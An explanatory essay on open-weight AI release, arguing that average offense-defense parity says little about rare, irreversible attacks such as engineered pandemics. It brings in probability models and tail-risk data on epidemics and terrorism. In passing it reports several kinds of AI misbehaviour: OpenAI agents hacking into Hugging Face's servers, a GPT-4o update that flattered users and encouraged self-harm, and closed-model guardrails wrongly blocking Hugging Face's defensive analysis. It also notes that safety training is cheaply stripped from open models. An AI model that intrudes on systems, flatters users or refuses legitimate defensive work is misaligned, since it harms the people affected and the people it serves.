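# Irreversible Catastrophic Attacks and the Limits of Average Offense-Defense Parity in Open AI Release

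## What is the dispute about open models and attacks that cannot be undone?

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A company that publishes one gives the same capability to people who protect computer networks or develop vaccines and to people who might carry out attacks. Supporters of open release often argue that defenders gain at least as much as attackers. Critics reply that even if this is true across thousands of ordinary incidents, it may be weak evidence about a deliberate pandemic or a lasting collapse of infrastructure. Such attacks would be very rare, and nobody could undo the harm.

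### What publishing the weights changes

Weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that training adjusts until the model produces useful outputs. They hold what the model has learned, so anyone with the file of weights and enough computing power can run the model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the file costs almost nothing.

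A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and users reach it only through the developer's service. Many arrangements lie between total secrecy and total openness. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, draws the critical line where the public can download the weights, because the developer then loses operational control. "Open-weight" is a looser label than "open source" because most developers who publish weights keep the training code and data private.

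The clearest loss when a developer releases a model's weights is the ability to recall the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts that episode with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that users were downloading more than three million times a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have issued a corrected version but could not have made anyone use it. Hosting sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues count as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person can still find a copy elsewhere.

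A developer that runs a closed model can also watch how customers use it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a recent case. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and it banned the accounts. When a model runs on its users' own hardware, nobody keeps a comparable central log of its use.

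Open release also weakens safeguards. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests and add filters, but a user with the weights can remove the filters and retrain the model. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, tested several open-weight models and found that removing the safeguards was cheap and within reach of many capable actors. Steph Guerra, who leads that work, adds in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that information from a model is one small step on a long path to an attack, with technical, operational and motivational barriers along the way.

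Users of open models value the same absence of central control. A hospital can run a model without sending patient records to an outside company, and a university that could not afford to train a model can adapt one to a minority language. Casper and colleagues credit the release of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with allowing independent researchers to do safety research on a system close to the frontier.

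### Two kinds of irreversibility

Writers on open models use the word "irreversible" for both the release and the harm. A release is irreversible because nobody can call the weights back. Harm is irreversible if nobody can repair it at any price, or not within a time that matters to those affected. When *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes model risks as spreading "internationally and irreversibly" after a release, the phrase refers to the spread, not to how bad the harm might be.

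A release can be irrevocable without doing lasting damage. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published WizardLM 2, a language model, and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded it and posted copies elsewhere, so nobody can now remove it from the internet. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, which reports the episode, mentions no injury to anyone.

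Harm can be irreparable even when no model weights have been published. In 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked three Tokyo commuter lines with sarin, a nerve gas, and killed 13 people. Biosecurity specialists still cite the case, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), although it did not involve AI. The same article describes research from the University of Cambridge on Boko Haram militants who used ChatGPT, Claude and other AI tools in combat operations and weapons engineering. OpenAI and Anthropic can shut down accounts on their closed services, but this does not undo what the account holders have already done.

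Every killing is irreversible in this sense, so the attacks at issue are also defined by their scale. The fear is of an attack that kills a great many people or destroys something a society cannot rebuild. The two kinds of irreversibility cause different problems. If the harm is irreparable, a society can learn from a first disaster only after suffering permanent losses. If the release is also irrevocable, the society cannot then make the most obvious response, which is to take the tool away before the next attacker uses it.

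### What "balance" means

The offense-defense balance is how easily attackers can cause harm compared with how easily defenders can prevent, limit or repair it. Scholars of international relations first applied the idea to conflict between states and to weapons such as the machine gun. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) extended it to knowledge, comparing how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders.

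An earlier dispute of this kind began in February 2019, when OpenAI held back the full weights of GPT-2, a text generator, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics answered with arguments from computer security, where researchers routinely publish software flaws after giving the vendor time to fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe, writing later, thought the comparison was hasty. Programmers can often write a patch in weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Other fields may have no such remedy. For example, some viruses resist vaccination, and HIV still had no vaccine when they wrote. They argued that whether disclosure favours defenders depends on how much attackers could have found out anyway, whether a good remedy exists, and how easily it spreads.

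"Balance" can also refer to several quantities. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) distinguishes the incentive to attack, the extent of the damage, and the difficulty or efficiency of each side's task, among other senses. These can move in opposite directions. If a new tool let banks stop most frauds but made the few that succeeded far larger, defence would gain when measured by the number of incidents but might lose ground when measured by the money lost.

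A technology also has no single fixed offense-defense balance. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* contains simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks on software flaws, using formulas that relate each side's investment to its chance of success. In both models, growing investment favours the attacker when spending is low and the defender when it is high.

Average parity means that, across all incidents, new capability helps defenders about as much as attackers. The natural support for this claim is typical-case evidence, such as incident counts, average losses, and records of what most people do with a model. Developers can also test for the worst case. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published in August 2025, describes how researchers deliberately trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared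 the result with other models. They wanted to know what the worst actors could do with the model, which no one can learn from past incidents before a model is released.

### The exchange of July 2026

The dispute became public in July 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached the performance of leading American systems at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was considering action against open models. On 24 July, an open letter from 25 companies and organisations, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The signatories included Microsoft, Meta and the security firm CrowdStrike. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, and the number of companies later passed 70.

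The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers cannot control weights once they are released, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Their security case is about cyberattacks. They argue that attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable strength, and that open models "broaden defensive capability" because many teams can find and fix weaknesses. They also argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that a few providers become single points of failure. They would rather evaluate models and tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms" than assume that closed systems are safer by default.

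An incident from the same month lends the cyber argument some support. Hugging Face, the main public library of open models, used open-weight models to help investigate after OpenAI's agents hacked into its servers. CBS News reports that guardrails on closed Claude models had blocked the company's analysis because they misclassified it as an attempted exploit. This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model whose restrictions they control. But Hugging Face survived the break-in and could investigate it, and the letter contains no argument about biology.

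Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had not signed. He replied on 27 July in a post published by Anthropic. He said he had never advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because dangerous users are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He disagreed with the signatories that wide access must favour defence, and thought it at least as likely to favour attack.

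Amodei gives the example of biology, where he worries that sufficiently capable models may let people turn viruses into pandemic weapons quickly, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into production. He wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release, and says this testing should show whether open models add risk.

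Both camps have money at stake, though this does not affect whether their arguments are sound. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that White House adviser David Sacks and others accused the company of using safety to defend its business. Several signatories publish open models or sell the hardware that runs them.

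Neither side is asking for a ban, and much of the remaining disagreement is about when evidence is needed. Waiting for demonstrated harm works well if the first harm is small, but very badly if it is the catastrophe. Testing models before release avoids the wait but may not settle whether they are safe. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

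Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026) defends waiting. It argues that AI will double the effectiveness of bioterrorism before multiplying it a thousandfold, so a small attack should come first, and that governments that resist preparing for a disaster will react sharply once a small one occurs. The strongest objection, which the essay acknowledges, is that bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast that nobody may attempt an attack in the interval. The essay predicts in response that AI will make attempts more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone will alarm governments in time.

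### The argument in premises

The case against relying on average parity runs as follows.

1. Across all incidents taken together, open weights help defenders about as much as attackers.
2. Some possible attacks are rare, and their harm is irreversible.
3. Defence against those attacks is reactive: defenders can produce or deploy the decisive remedy only after the attack has begun.
4. One success is enough to cause the harm, however many other attempts fail.
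5. Typical-case evidence therefore cannot, by itself, clear a model for release.

Average parity between offensive and defensive AI is an unsettled empirical claim. Bengio and colleagues call the balance uncertain, and Zhang cites early polling in which experts leaned towards offence having the advantage, at least in the short term. The argument assumes parity for the sake of discussion, but its reasoning would be the same if defenders were somewhat ahead on average.

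The claim that some attacks are rare and irreversible depends partly on the empirical question of whether such attacks are feasible, and partly on a decision about how long recovery can take before the harm counts as permanent. Whether defence is reactive is also an empirical question, and the answer may differ by field, as it seems to for software patches and vaccines.

One successful attack is enough partly by definition, because defenders cannot repair an irreparable harm by stopping later attacks. Whether a single success would be catastrophic in scale is an empirical question. Zhang describes the asymmetry in cybersecurity, where an attacker needs one working exploit and defenders must guard every route. In Guerra's account of biology, the asymmetry favors defenders within any single attempt, because the attacker has to get through every stage and defenders may need to block only one.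 These descriptions can both be true if many people make attempts and each attempt has many stages.

The conclusion is a claim about inference, so no incident count could directly confirm or refute it. It depends on an unstated assumption that frequent small incidents carry little information about rare large ones. It does not imply that a particular model is dangerous or that withholding the weights would help. A developer could still justify a release with other evidence, such as worst-case tests or an estimate of marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds over a stated baseline. That evidence has to be good enough when the weights are published, because nobody can recall them.

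## Why can one successful attack outweigh many that are stopped?

A bank can judge its defences against card fraud by averages. Suppose criminals attempt 100,000 frauds a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs the bank $500. The bank loses about $1 million a year. If the criminals and the bank both get better tools and the success rate stays at 2%, the loss stays near $1 million. The bank covers it from fees and studies the frauds that worked to block similar ones next year.

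Average parity protects the bank because the frauds are many and separate, so good and bad luck nearly cancel out over a year. Each card's limit also caps each loss, and the bank has time between frauds to learn and make repairs.

After a terminal loss, the defender cannot carry on, so it has no chance to learn from the attack or repair the damage. The money a bank saves by stopping 99 frauds helps cover the loss from the hundredth, but stopping 99 deliberate pandemics gives a country no way to make up for the deaths in the hundredth.

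The other conditions do not hold when a loss spreads by itself. One release of a contagious pathogen, or of a program that copies itself, can harm people the attacker never targeted. Those harms share one cause, so they are not separate incidents, and no equivalent of a card limit caps their total.

### The chance of at least one success

Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds and n the number of attempts. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the odds of another, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

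1 − (1 − p)^n

If defenders have a 99% chance of stopping each of 100 independent attacks, the chance that they stop all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

Now suppose that an open model gives defenders tools that halve each attempt's chance of success, to 0.5%, but also allows twice as many people to try. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is 1 − 0.995^200, which is again 63%. The share of attempts that fail has risen from 99% to 99.5%, but the danger is the same. When p is small, the chance of at least one success depends almost entirely on n times p, the expected number of successes, which doesn't change when p halves and n doubles.

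This arithmetic is a weaker argument against open release than it may seem, because a release that leaves the product unchanged preserves a danger without adding to it. The more serious worry is that parity across all incidents can hide a change in the rare ones. In an invented example, there are 100,000 ordinary attacks and ten catastrophic attempts a year. After a release, the success rate of ordinary attacks falls from 2% to 1.9%, while that of catastrophic attempts rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. An incident count would show defenders gaining, with about 100 fewer successful attacks a year, even though the yearly chance of a catastrophe has doubled from 1% to 2%.

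Yearly risks build up by the same formula. A constant 1% annual risk leaves a 37% chance of surviving a century, and a constant 2% risk leaves 13%. If the risk instead started at 1% and halved every decade, the chance would be 82%. A temporary period of danger is therefore much easier to survive than a permanent one that starts at the same level.

### Destructive power in many hands

The number of attempts depends on how many people can make one and how many of them want to. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) models how long a civilisation lasts once many individuals could end it. The model has two parameters, one for the lethality of the civilisation's biotechnology and one for the psychology and social conditions of its people. In the model, a civilisation's lifespan is always less than one divided by the product of these parameters.

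*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) calculates that if each of about 180,000 people had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a plague that ended civilisation, the median lifespan of a civilisation would be 3.8 years. That is how many people wrote five or more scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, the paper's rough measure of who has sophisticated knowledge.

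The one-in-a-million figure is an assumption, and probably too high for the period so far. A civilisation that had run that risk since 2015 would have had only about a 14% chance of reaching 2026, although only a civilisation that survived could make this calculation. In a second calculation from the same paper, 2,755 possible culprits each have a one-in-a-million chance per year, and the median lifespan of the civilisation is 251 years. If one of them instead has a 15% yearly chance, the median drops to 4.2 years. One capable and determined group can add more risk than thousands of people with negligible odds, so the number of people with access to a technology is a poor guide to the danger by itself.

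The best-known form of this worry comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His 2019 paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that cannot be put back. Most have been white, for beneficial inventions, or grey, for mixed ones. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from acting illegally, no world body can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly as a result. Bostrom defines devastation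 as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade.

Two of Bostrom's imagined scenarios require the same effort but differ in how far the harm from one successful attack spreads. In both, five semi-skilled people need a year of work to produce a weapon. If the weapon is a small nuclear bomb, Bostrom thinks most cities might well escape. If it is a biological agent that can kill billions from a single point of release, he expects civilisation to fall within a few years.

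The law of large numbers lets the bank plan around its average fraud. Bostrom argues that the same law makes it nearly certain that somebody in a large enough population will want to use the weapon. He calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false.

*Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply on the blog Overcoming Bias, questions the popular belief that technology is already making small groups more destructive. Its author had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, germs, hacking or similar harms, and warned that reasoning from very unlikely extremes can produce bad policy. Asking for data is a fair response to claims that the danger is already rising, but it has less force against Bostrom's own claim, which concerns technologies that do not yet exist.

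### The attacker has to succeed at every step

A real attack requires the attacker to complete a series of steps, whereas the argument so far has treated each attempt as a single chance event. The need to succeed at every step is the main objection to the at-least-one-success argument, and it is what Guerra means when she says that biology favours defenders within any single attempt.

If an attack requires k steps and the attacker has the same independent chance s of completing each one, the whole attack succeeds with probability s^k. With ten steps at 80% each, that is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Help that makes one step certain raises the total only to 13%, while help that raises every step to 90% brings it to 35%.

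The chain calculation gives p for one attempt, which the formula for many attempts then uses. The two calculations are compatible, as the results for a ten-step attack show.

| Chance at each step | One attempt | Ten attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 80% | 11% | 68% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | 99% | over 99.9% |

If an attack requires k steps, each with a chance s of success, attackers can expect one success in 1/s^k attempts. If they make far fewer attempts than that, every attempt will probably fail. For a ten-step attack, attackers can expect one success in 1,024 attempts when each step has a 50% chance of success, and one in about nine when each has an 80% chance. A difficult attack is therefore unlikely to succeed if only a handful of groups ever try it, but a handful may be enough if AI improves their chances at most steps.

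An attacker's odds also depend heavily on whether they can repeat a failed step. With two tries at each step, an 80% chance of completing it becomes 96%, and the ten-step attack succeeds 66% of the time instead of 11%. Chains therefore protect best where a failure uses up substantial resources or exposes the attacker, and less where the attacker can retry easily and unseen, as people who probe software often can.

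### Correlated defences

Both calculations treat failures as independent, but real defences share suppliers, software and habits. Within one attack, a shared weakness helps the attacker, because layered defence works only to the extent that the layers fail for different reasons. If the same stolen password opens all ten doors, an attacker with an 80% chance of stealing it has an 80% chance of getting through, not 11%.

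Correlation between the outcomes of attacks can lower the chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a defence has a flaw that lets every attack through, and that otherwise it stops them all. Each attack then has a 1% chance of success, but the chance that at least one in 100 succeeds is also 1%, compared with 63% if the attacks were independent. However, if the flaw exists, all 100 succeed.

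When defenders could repair the damage from each attack separately, such a cluster may be the worst outcome, because it can overwhelm them. It adds little to the harm from a terminal attack, since one success was already enough. The July letter raised a related concern about correlation when it warned that a few closed providers could become single points of failure. A popular open model could create the same problem if most defenders relied on it and it had a blind spot.

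### What happens when both sides invest more

In the calculation with 200 attempts, the gains on each side cancelled because of the numbers chosen. Equal gains need not cancel in the models in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, because the balance shifts as both sides invest more. A is the attacker's investment and D is the defender's.

Their cyber model concerns zero-days, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. A system has N flaws, each unit of effort finds one on average, and the two sides search at random. Until one side has found everything, the attacker can expect to hold

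A × (N − D) / N

zero-days. Take ten flaws and equal effort. If each side finds two, the attacker can expect to hold 1.6 flaws that the defender has missed. If each finds five, the figure rises to 2.5. At eight it is back to 1.6, and at ten it is zero. The two sides are at parity in investment throughout, yet the attacker's prospects rise and then fall.

Garfinkel and Dafoe explain the rise by gaps, since two random searches at first turn up different flaws. The fall comes when the defender has covered nearly everything. They give four conditions that together guarantee the pattern:

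- a defender who fully covers a point of attack can hold it;
- with enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point;
- at some lower level of investment, the attacker can exploit a gap;
- the attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, and succeeds to some degree if it succeeds anywhere.

Defenders do better if they tend to find the same flaws as attackers, perhaps because both use similar automated tools. This is a modest argument for giving both sides the same model.

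The formula gives an expected number, but for an irreversible attack, the chance of at least one success matters more. Suppose each side has found nine of the ten flaws. The attacker then holds a zero-day unless both sides missed the same flaw, so the chance of holding one is 90%. Finding most of the flaws therefore gives defenders little protection if a single flaw is enough to cause the harm. The model also leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep introducing, so in practice defenders would have to find flaws faster than programmers create them.

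Missile defence seems to behave differently. In the formula Garfinkel and Dafoe use, a fixed ratio of interceptors to missiles lets a fixed share of missiles through, so the number of hits rises in proportion to the size of the attack. If each missile faces one interceptor that works 90% of the time, on average one missile out of ten gets through, or ten out of 100. The damage therefore keeps growing even though parity holds. Adding interceptors might never stop every missile, because the interceptors could get in one another's way.

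They leave attacks with pathogens to future work, and their models cover only one round of conflict. They expect that several rounds would not usually change the pattern, but they have not explored this in depth. Whether a deliberate pandemic is more like the software case or the missile case depends on whether defenders can ever cover every point of attack.

### Who can use the knowledge, and who can deploy a fix?

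Shevlane and Dafoe place the attackers who gain most from a publication in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Different kinds of release extend this zone to different people. Published weights are especially useful to people who lack the money to train a model themselves, and so add those people to the n above.

Knowledge helps defenders only if they can use it, and even a known remedy can be hard to deploy. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a researcher who, in 2003, published a method for working out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, and he conceded that no simple and fully effective countermeasure existed short of abandoning master keys. That would have required changing the locks by hand in each building.

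Sometimes knowing how an attack works barely helps anyone defend against it. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker, so publishing nuclear engineering research in the 1960s would have made India and Pakistan more able to destroy each other's cities without protecting either country.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They reasoned that AI misuse often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which are on average harder to change than software is to patch. They still expected some remedy to exist in many cases. Their paper offers a framework rather than measurements and deliberately leaves out the economic and scientific benefits of openness, so it cannot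 show whether a given release is worthwhile.

### Weakest links and best shots

Even when a good defence exists, its value depends on how the efforts of many defenders combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three rules. Under summation, protection depends on the total of everyone's contributions. Under the weakest-link rule it depends on the smallest contribution, and under the best-shot rule on the largest. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the rules with a besieged city, whose safety may depend on the total work its builders put into one wall, the height of the wall at its lowest point, or the height of the tallest of several walls.

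Average parity is a summation measure, meaning it adds up security across all defenders, so it can mislead when protection depends on the weakest one. If a hundred organisations share a network and 99 of them use a new model to fix their software, average security rises sharply, but an attacker who needs only one way in can still enter through the hundredth. Varian shows that when the cost of effort varies between defenders, adding more of them makes a summation system more reliable and a weakest-link system less so. Adding identical defenders does not make a weakest-link system less reliable, so the decline comes from the defenders who make the least effort.

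The case for open release is stronger under the best-shot rule. Vaccine research comes close to this rule, since one good vaccine can protect people everywhere, whichever laboratory developed it. Wide access to a capable model gives more laboratories a chance to produce that vaccine. But Hirshleifer found that voluntary effort falls furthest short under this rule, presumably because everyone can wait for someone else to do the work. The shortfall tends to be smaller under the weakest-link rule, since any one person's lapse can undo everyone's efforts.

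Varian also adds an attacker who weighs effort against gain. If defending takes little effort relative to the defender's potential loss, and attacking takes a lot relative to the attacker's potential gain, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter new attempts. Good defence can therefore reduce the number of attempts as well as their chance of success, an effect the formula leaves out because it holds n fixed. Most fraudsters probably respond to such incentives. A member of Bostrom's apocalyptic residual might value success so highly that the comparison reverses, and in Varian's model the defender must then make the maximum effort while the attacker keeps trying.

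## What can a record of small incidents tell us about rare large ones?

The formula for the probability of at least one success requires knowing p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Nobody knows p for catastrophic attacks, and the obvious method of counting past successes doesn't give a useful estimate when there have been none.

Suppose the true chance of an attack that kills 10 million people is 0.2% a year. Expected deaths are then 20,000 a year, but no twenty-year record can give an average near that figure. The chance that twenty years pass without such an attack is 0.998^20, or 96%, and the average is then zero. In the other 4% of cases, the average is at least 500,000 a year, which is 25 times the expected figure.

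Frequent ordinary attacks can hide the problem by making the data look plentiful. If they kill 200 people a year, the analyst will report about 200 expected deaths a year when the true figure, including catastrophes, is 20,200. The analyst would probably also miss a change in the danger. If an open model doubled the yearly chance of catastrophe to 0.4%, there would still be a 92% chance of twenty years without one. A record without a catastrophe is almost equally likely at either rate, so it barely helps the analyst tell them apart.

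### The rule of three

Years without an attack put an upper bound on the yearly chance of one. If that chance is r, the chance of n years in a row without an attack is (1 − r)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for r gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 25 years without an attack, the 95% upper bound is about 12% a year (11.3% by the exact formula). If the yearly chance were higher than that, there would have been a more than 95% chance of at least one attack by now.

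For an attack that kills 10 million people, a 12% yearly chance means 1.2 million expected deaths a year. But 12% is only an upper bound. The same 25 years without such an attack are also compatible with a yearly chance of 0.2%, one in a million or zero, so the record alone neither shows danger nor rules it out. Lowering the bound to 0.2% would take 1,500 years without such an attack.

Laplace's rule of succession turns the same record into a single estimate. It starts by assuming that every annual probability from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After n years without an event, it puts the chance of one in the next year at 1/(n + 2), which is 3.7% for 25 years. This figure depends mostly on the starting assumption, and an analyst who began by thinking high probabilities unlikely would get a much lower number from the same record.

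### Power laws and unstable averages

When a record contains events of many sizes, analysts can estimate how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. In a power law, the chance that an event is at least as large as x is proportional to x^−α, above some minimum size. The tail exponent α measures how quickly this chance falls as x grows. If α is 1, the chance falls to a tenth when x becomes ten times as large.

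*On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) illustrates power laws with the 600 largest American cities, which had an average population of about 166,000 in 2000. If city sizes followed a bell curve, the largest would have about 780,000 people, but New York had eight million. A power law fits the list well, and the average describes neither New York nor a typical small city.

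The exponent α determines how reliable an average is. We can sort events into bands by size, each covering sizes ten times those of the band below. Events one band up are ten times larger but 10^α times rarer, so expected harm changes by a factor of 10^(1 − α). If α is 1.4, each band contributes about 40% as much harm as the one below it, and the total is finite. If α is 0.7, each band contributes about twice as much, and the total grows without limit as larger bands are included.

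The theoretical mean is therefore infinite when α is 1 or less. The average of a real record then tends to rise as the record gets longer, because eventually a new event dwarfs all the earlier ones. When α is between 1 and 2, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, so a single event can still change the average a lot.

### What the history of epidemics shows

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of Covid-19. By its central estimates, the average death toll was 4.9 million and the median was 76,000. The Black Death accounts for 39% of the deaths, and without it the average would be 3.0 million. The less deadly half of the epidemics accounts for only about 0.2% of the deaths, so someone who studied only those would have missed almost all of the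 harm.

To test whether the mean is finite, Cirillo and Taleb divided the largest death toll by the sum of all the tolls. If the mean is finite, this ratio should approach zero as the list grows, but they saw no sign that it did. They then fitted a tail model to the epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths, roughly a third of the list. Their estimate corresponds to an α of about 0.62.

No epidemic can kill more people than are alive, so the true mean cannot be infinite. Cirillo and Taleb build this limit into their method. They stretch the scale of deaths so that the world's population, 7.7 billion in 2020, sits at infinity, then fit the tail and convert the result back. This gives a finite mean of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above the threshold, compared with a raw average of 13.9 million. The mean is still hard to measure, because much of the higher figure comes from possible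 epidemics larger than any on the list.

Old death tolls are also unreliable. Cirillo and Taleb made 10,000 altered copies of their data in which each toll could move by up to 20%, and another 10,000 that each left out one to seven epidemics. The fitted distributions still had an infinite mean before the population limit was applied. But historians disagree by much more than 20%, and estimates for the 1918 Spanish flu in the same data range from 17 million to 100 million deaths. Cirillo and Taleb say their conclusions also hold with all the low estimates or all the high ones.

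The estimate of α also depends on the cutoff, the death toll at which the fit starts. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the list and got an α of 0.34 with a cutoff of 33,000 deaths. The exponent kept rising as he raised the cutoff, so the data do not support a single value. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, would produce the same rise. It is heavy-tailed but has a finite mean. A power law did about as well as the log-normal only for the 21 largest epidemics. When Corral simulated 72 log-normal epidemics, the ratio of the largest death toll to the total behaved much as it had in the real data, so the ratio test cannot show that the mean is infinite.

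Corral's objection weakens the claim that the mean is infinite, but even a finite mean can be far from the average of the 72 epidemics on the list. If no epidemic can kill more than 7.7 billion people, his fitted log-normal implies a mean of about 14 million deaths per epidemic, nearly three times the average on the list.

Contagion helps to explain why death tolls vary so much, because modest differences in growth become enormous differences in deaths. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, points out that an epidemic's growth rate can have a thin tail even when its death toll has a very heavy one. An outbreak that starts with one case reaches about 1,000 cases after ten doublings and about a million after twenty.

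*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) avoids the population limit by measuring intensity, the deaths per year as a share of everyone then alive. It covers 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, of which 182 had usable figures for deaths and duration. It stops at 1945 because vaccines and treatments later changed how epidemics ended. The tail exponent was 0.71, which means that an epidemic ten times as intense is only about five times as rare.

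They also treated the number of epidemics separately from their intensity. The number per year varied ninefold over the centuries, but they assumed the distribution of intensities stayed the same. Under that assumption, the yearly chance of an epidemic as intense as the Spanish flu ranged from 0.11% to 0.89%, and at the recent rate of outbreaks one would occur about every 880 years.

Marani and colleagues originally put that interval at 400 years, with a 95% range of 332 to 489. *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, published in March 2023, also lowered the estimated chance of living through a pandemic as intense as an uncontrolled Covid-19 from 38% to 17%. The corrected interval is far outside the original 95% range because a confidence interval allows for chance variation in the data but not for mistakes in the analysis.

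Both studies are about natural epidemics. They are good evidence that a contagious disease can cause far more harm than one would expect from most outbreaks, but they are not evidence of how often somebody will release a disease on purpose.

### Can small attacks predict large ones?

Terrorism provides the best evidence that small incidents can be informative. Clauset and colleagues examined 9,101 deadly attacks since 1968, which killed 4.35 people on average. The largest, in New York on 11 September 2001, killed 2,749. The sizes of the larger attacks followed a power law with an α of about 1.4. (The paper gives 2.4, because it describes the frequency of attacks of exactly a given size, rather than at least that size.)

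Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used smaller attacks to estimate how likely the largest one was. They removed the September 11 attack in New York from a database of 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007, leaving a largest death toll of about 500. They then drew thousands of random samples from the remaining attacks, fitted a curve to the tail of each, and calculated the chance of at least one attack as large as the one they had removed. Over the forty years, that chance was 11% with a log-normal curve, 19% with another type of curve, and 30% to 35% with power laws, so an attack of that size was not a statistical outlier under any of them.

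Clauset and Woodard (2014) suggested in *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* that much less severe events may allow accurate estimates of the chance of large ones. If that holds generally, it undermines the assumption that frequent small incidents carry little information about catastrophes.

But the New York attack was less than six times as deadly as the next largest, while one that killed 10 million people would be 20,000 times as deadly as that next largest attack. Extended that far, the power law for terrorism gives a yearly chance of about one in ten million. That estimate deserves little trust, because most of the data come from bombs and guns, which can't spread from person to person. Still, anyone who thinks the yearly chance is close to 0.2% can't have got that figure from the record of terrorism, so they need to argue that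 a new kind of attack has become possible.

Fitting a single curve can also hide differences between kinds of attack. In the early part of the database, which consists mainly of international attacks, α was about 0.9, low enough to make the mean infinite, compared with 1.4 for the whole database. Too few biological terrorist attacks are on record for a similar comparison. Clauset and Woodard estimated the chance that a chemical or biological attack would have matched the New York death toll, with a 90% interval of 0 to 8.5%.

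### When the record describes a different process

All these estimates assume that the process behind the events is reasonably stable. Clauset and Woodard say it would be foolish to believe this in a strong sense, but they found that the share of deadly attacks that killed ten or more people stayed at around 8% between 1999 and 2006. Over the same period, the number of deadly attacks a year rose from 180 to 3,555, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

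If AI only allowed more people to carry out familiar kinds of attack, analysts could keep the curve fitted to past attacks and change the number of attacks. Clauset and Woodard's forecasts for 2012 to 2021 worked this way. The chance of another attack on the scale of September 11 was 4% to 12% with 400 deadly attacks a year and 64% to 94% with 10,000, depending on the curve used.

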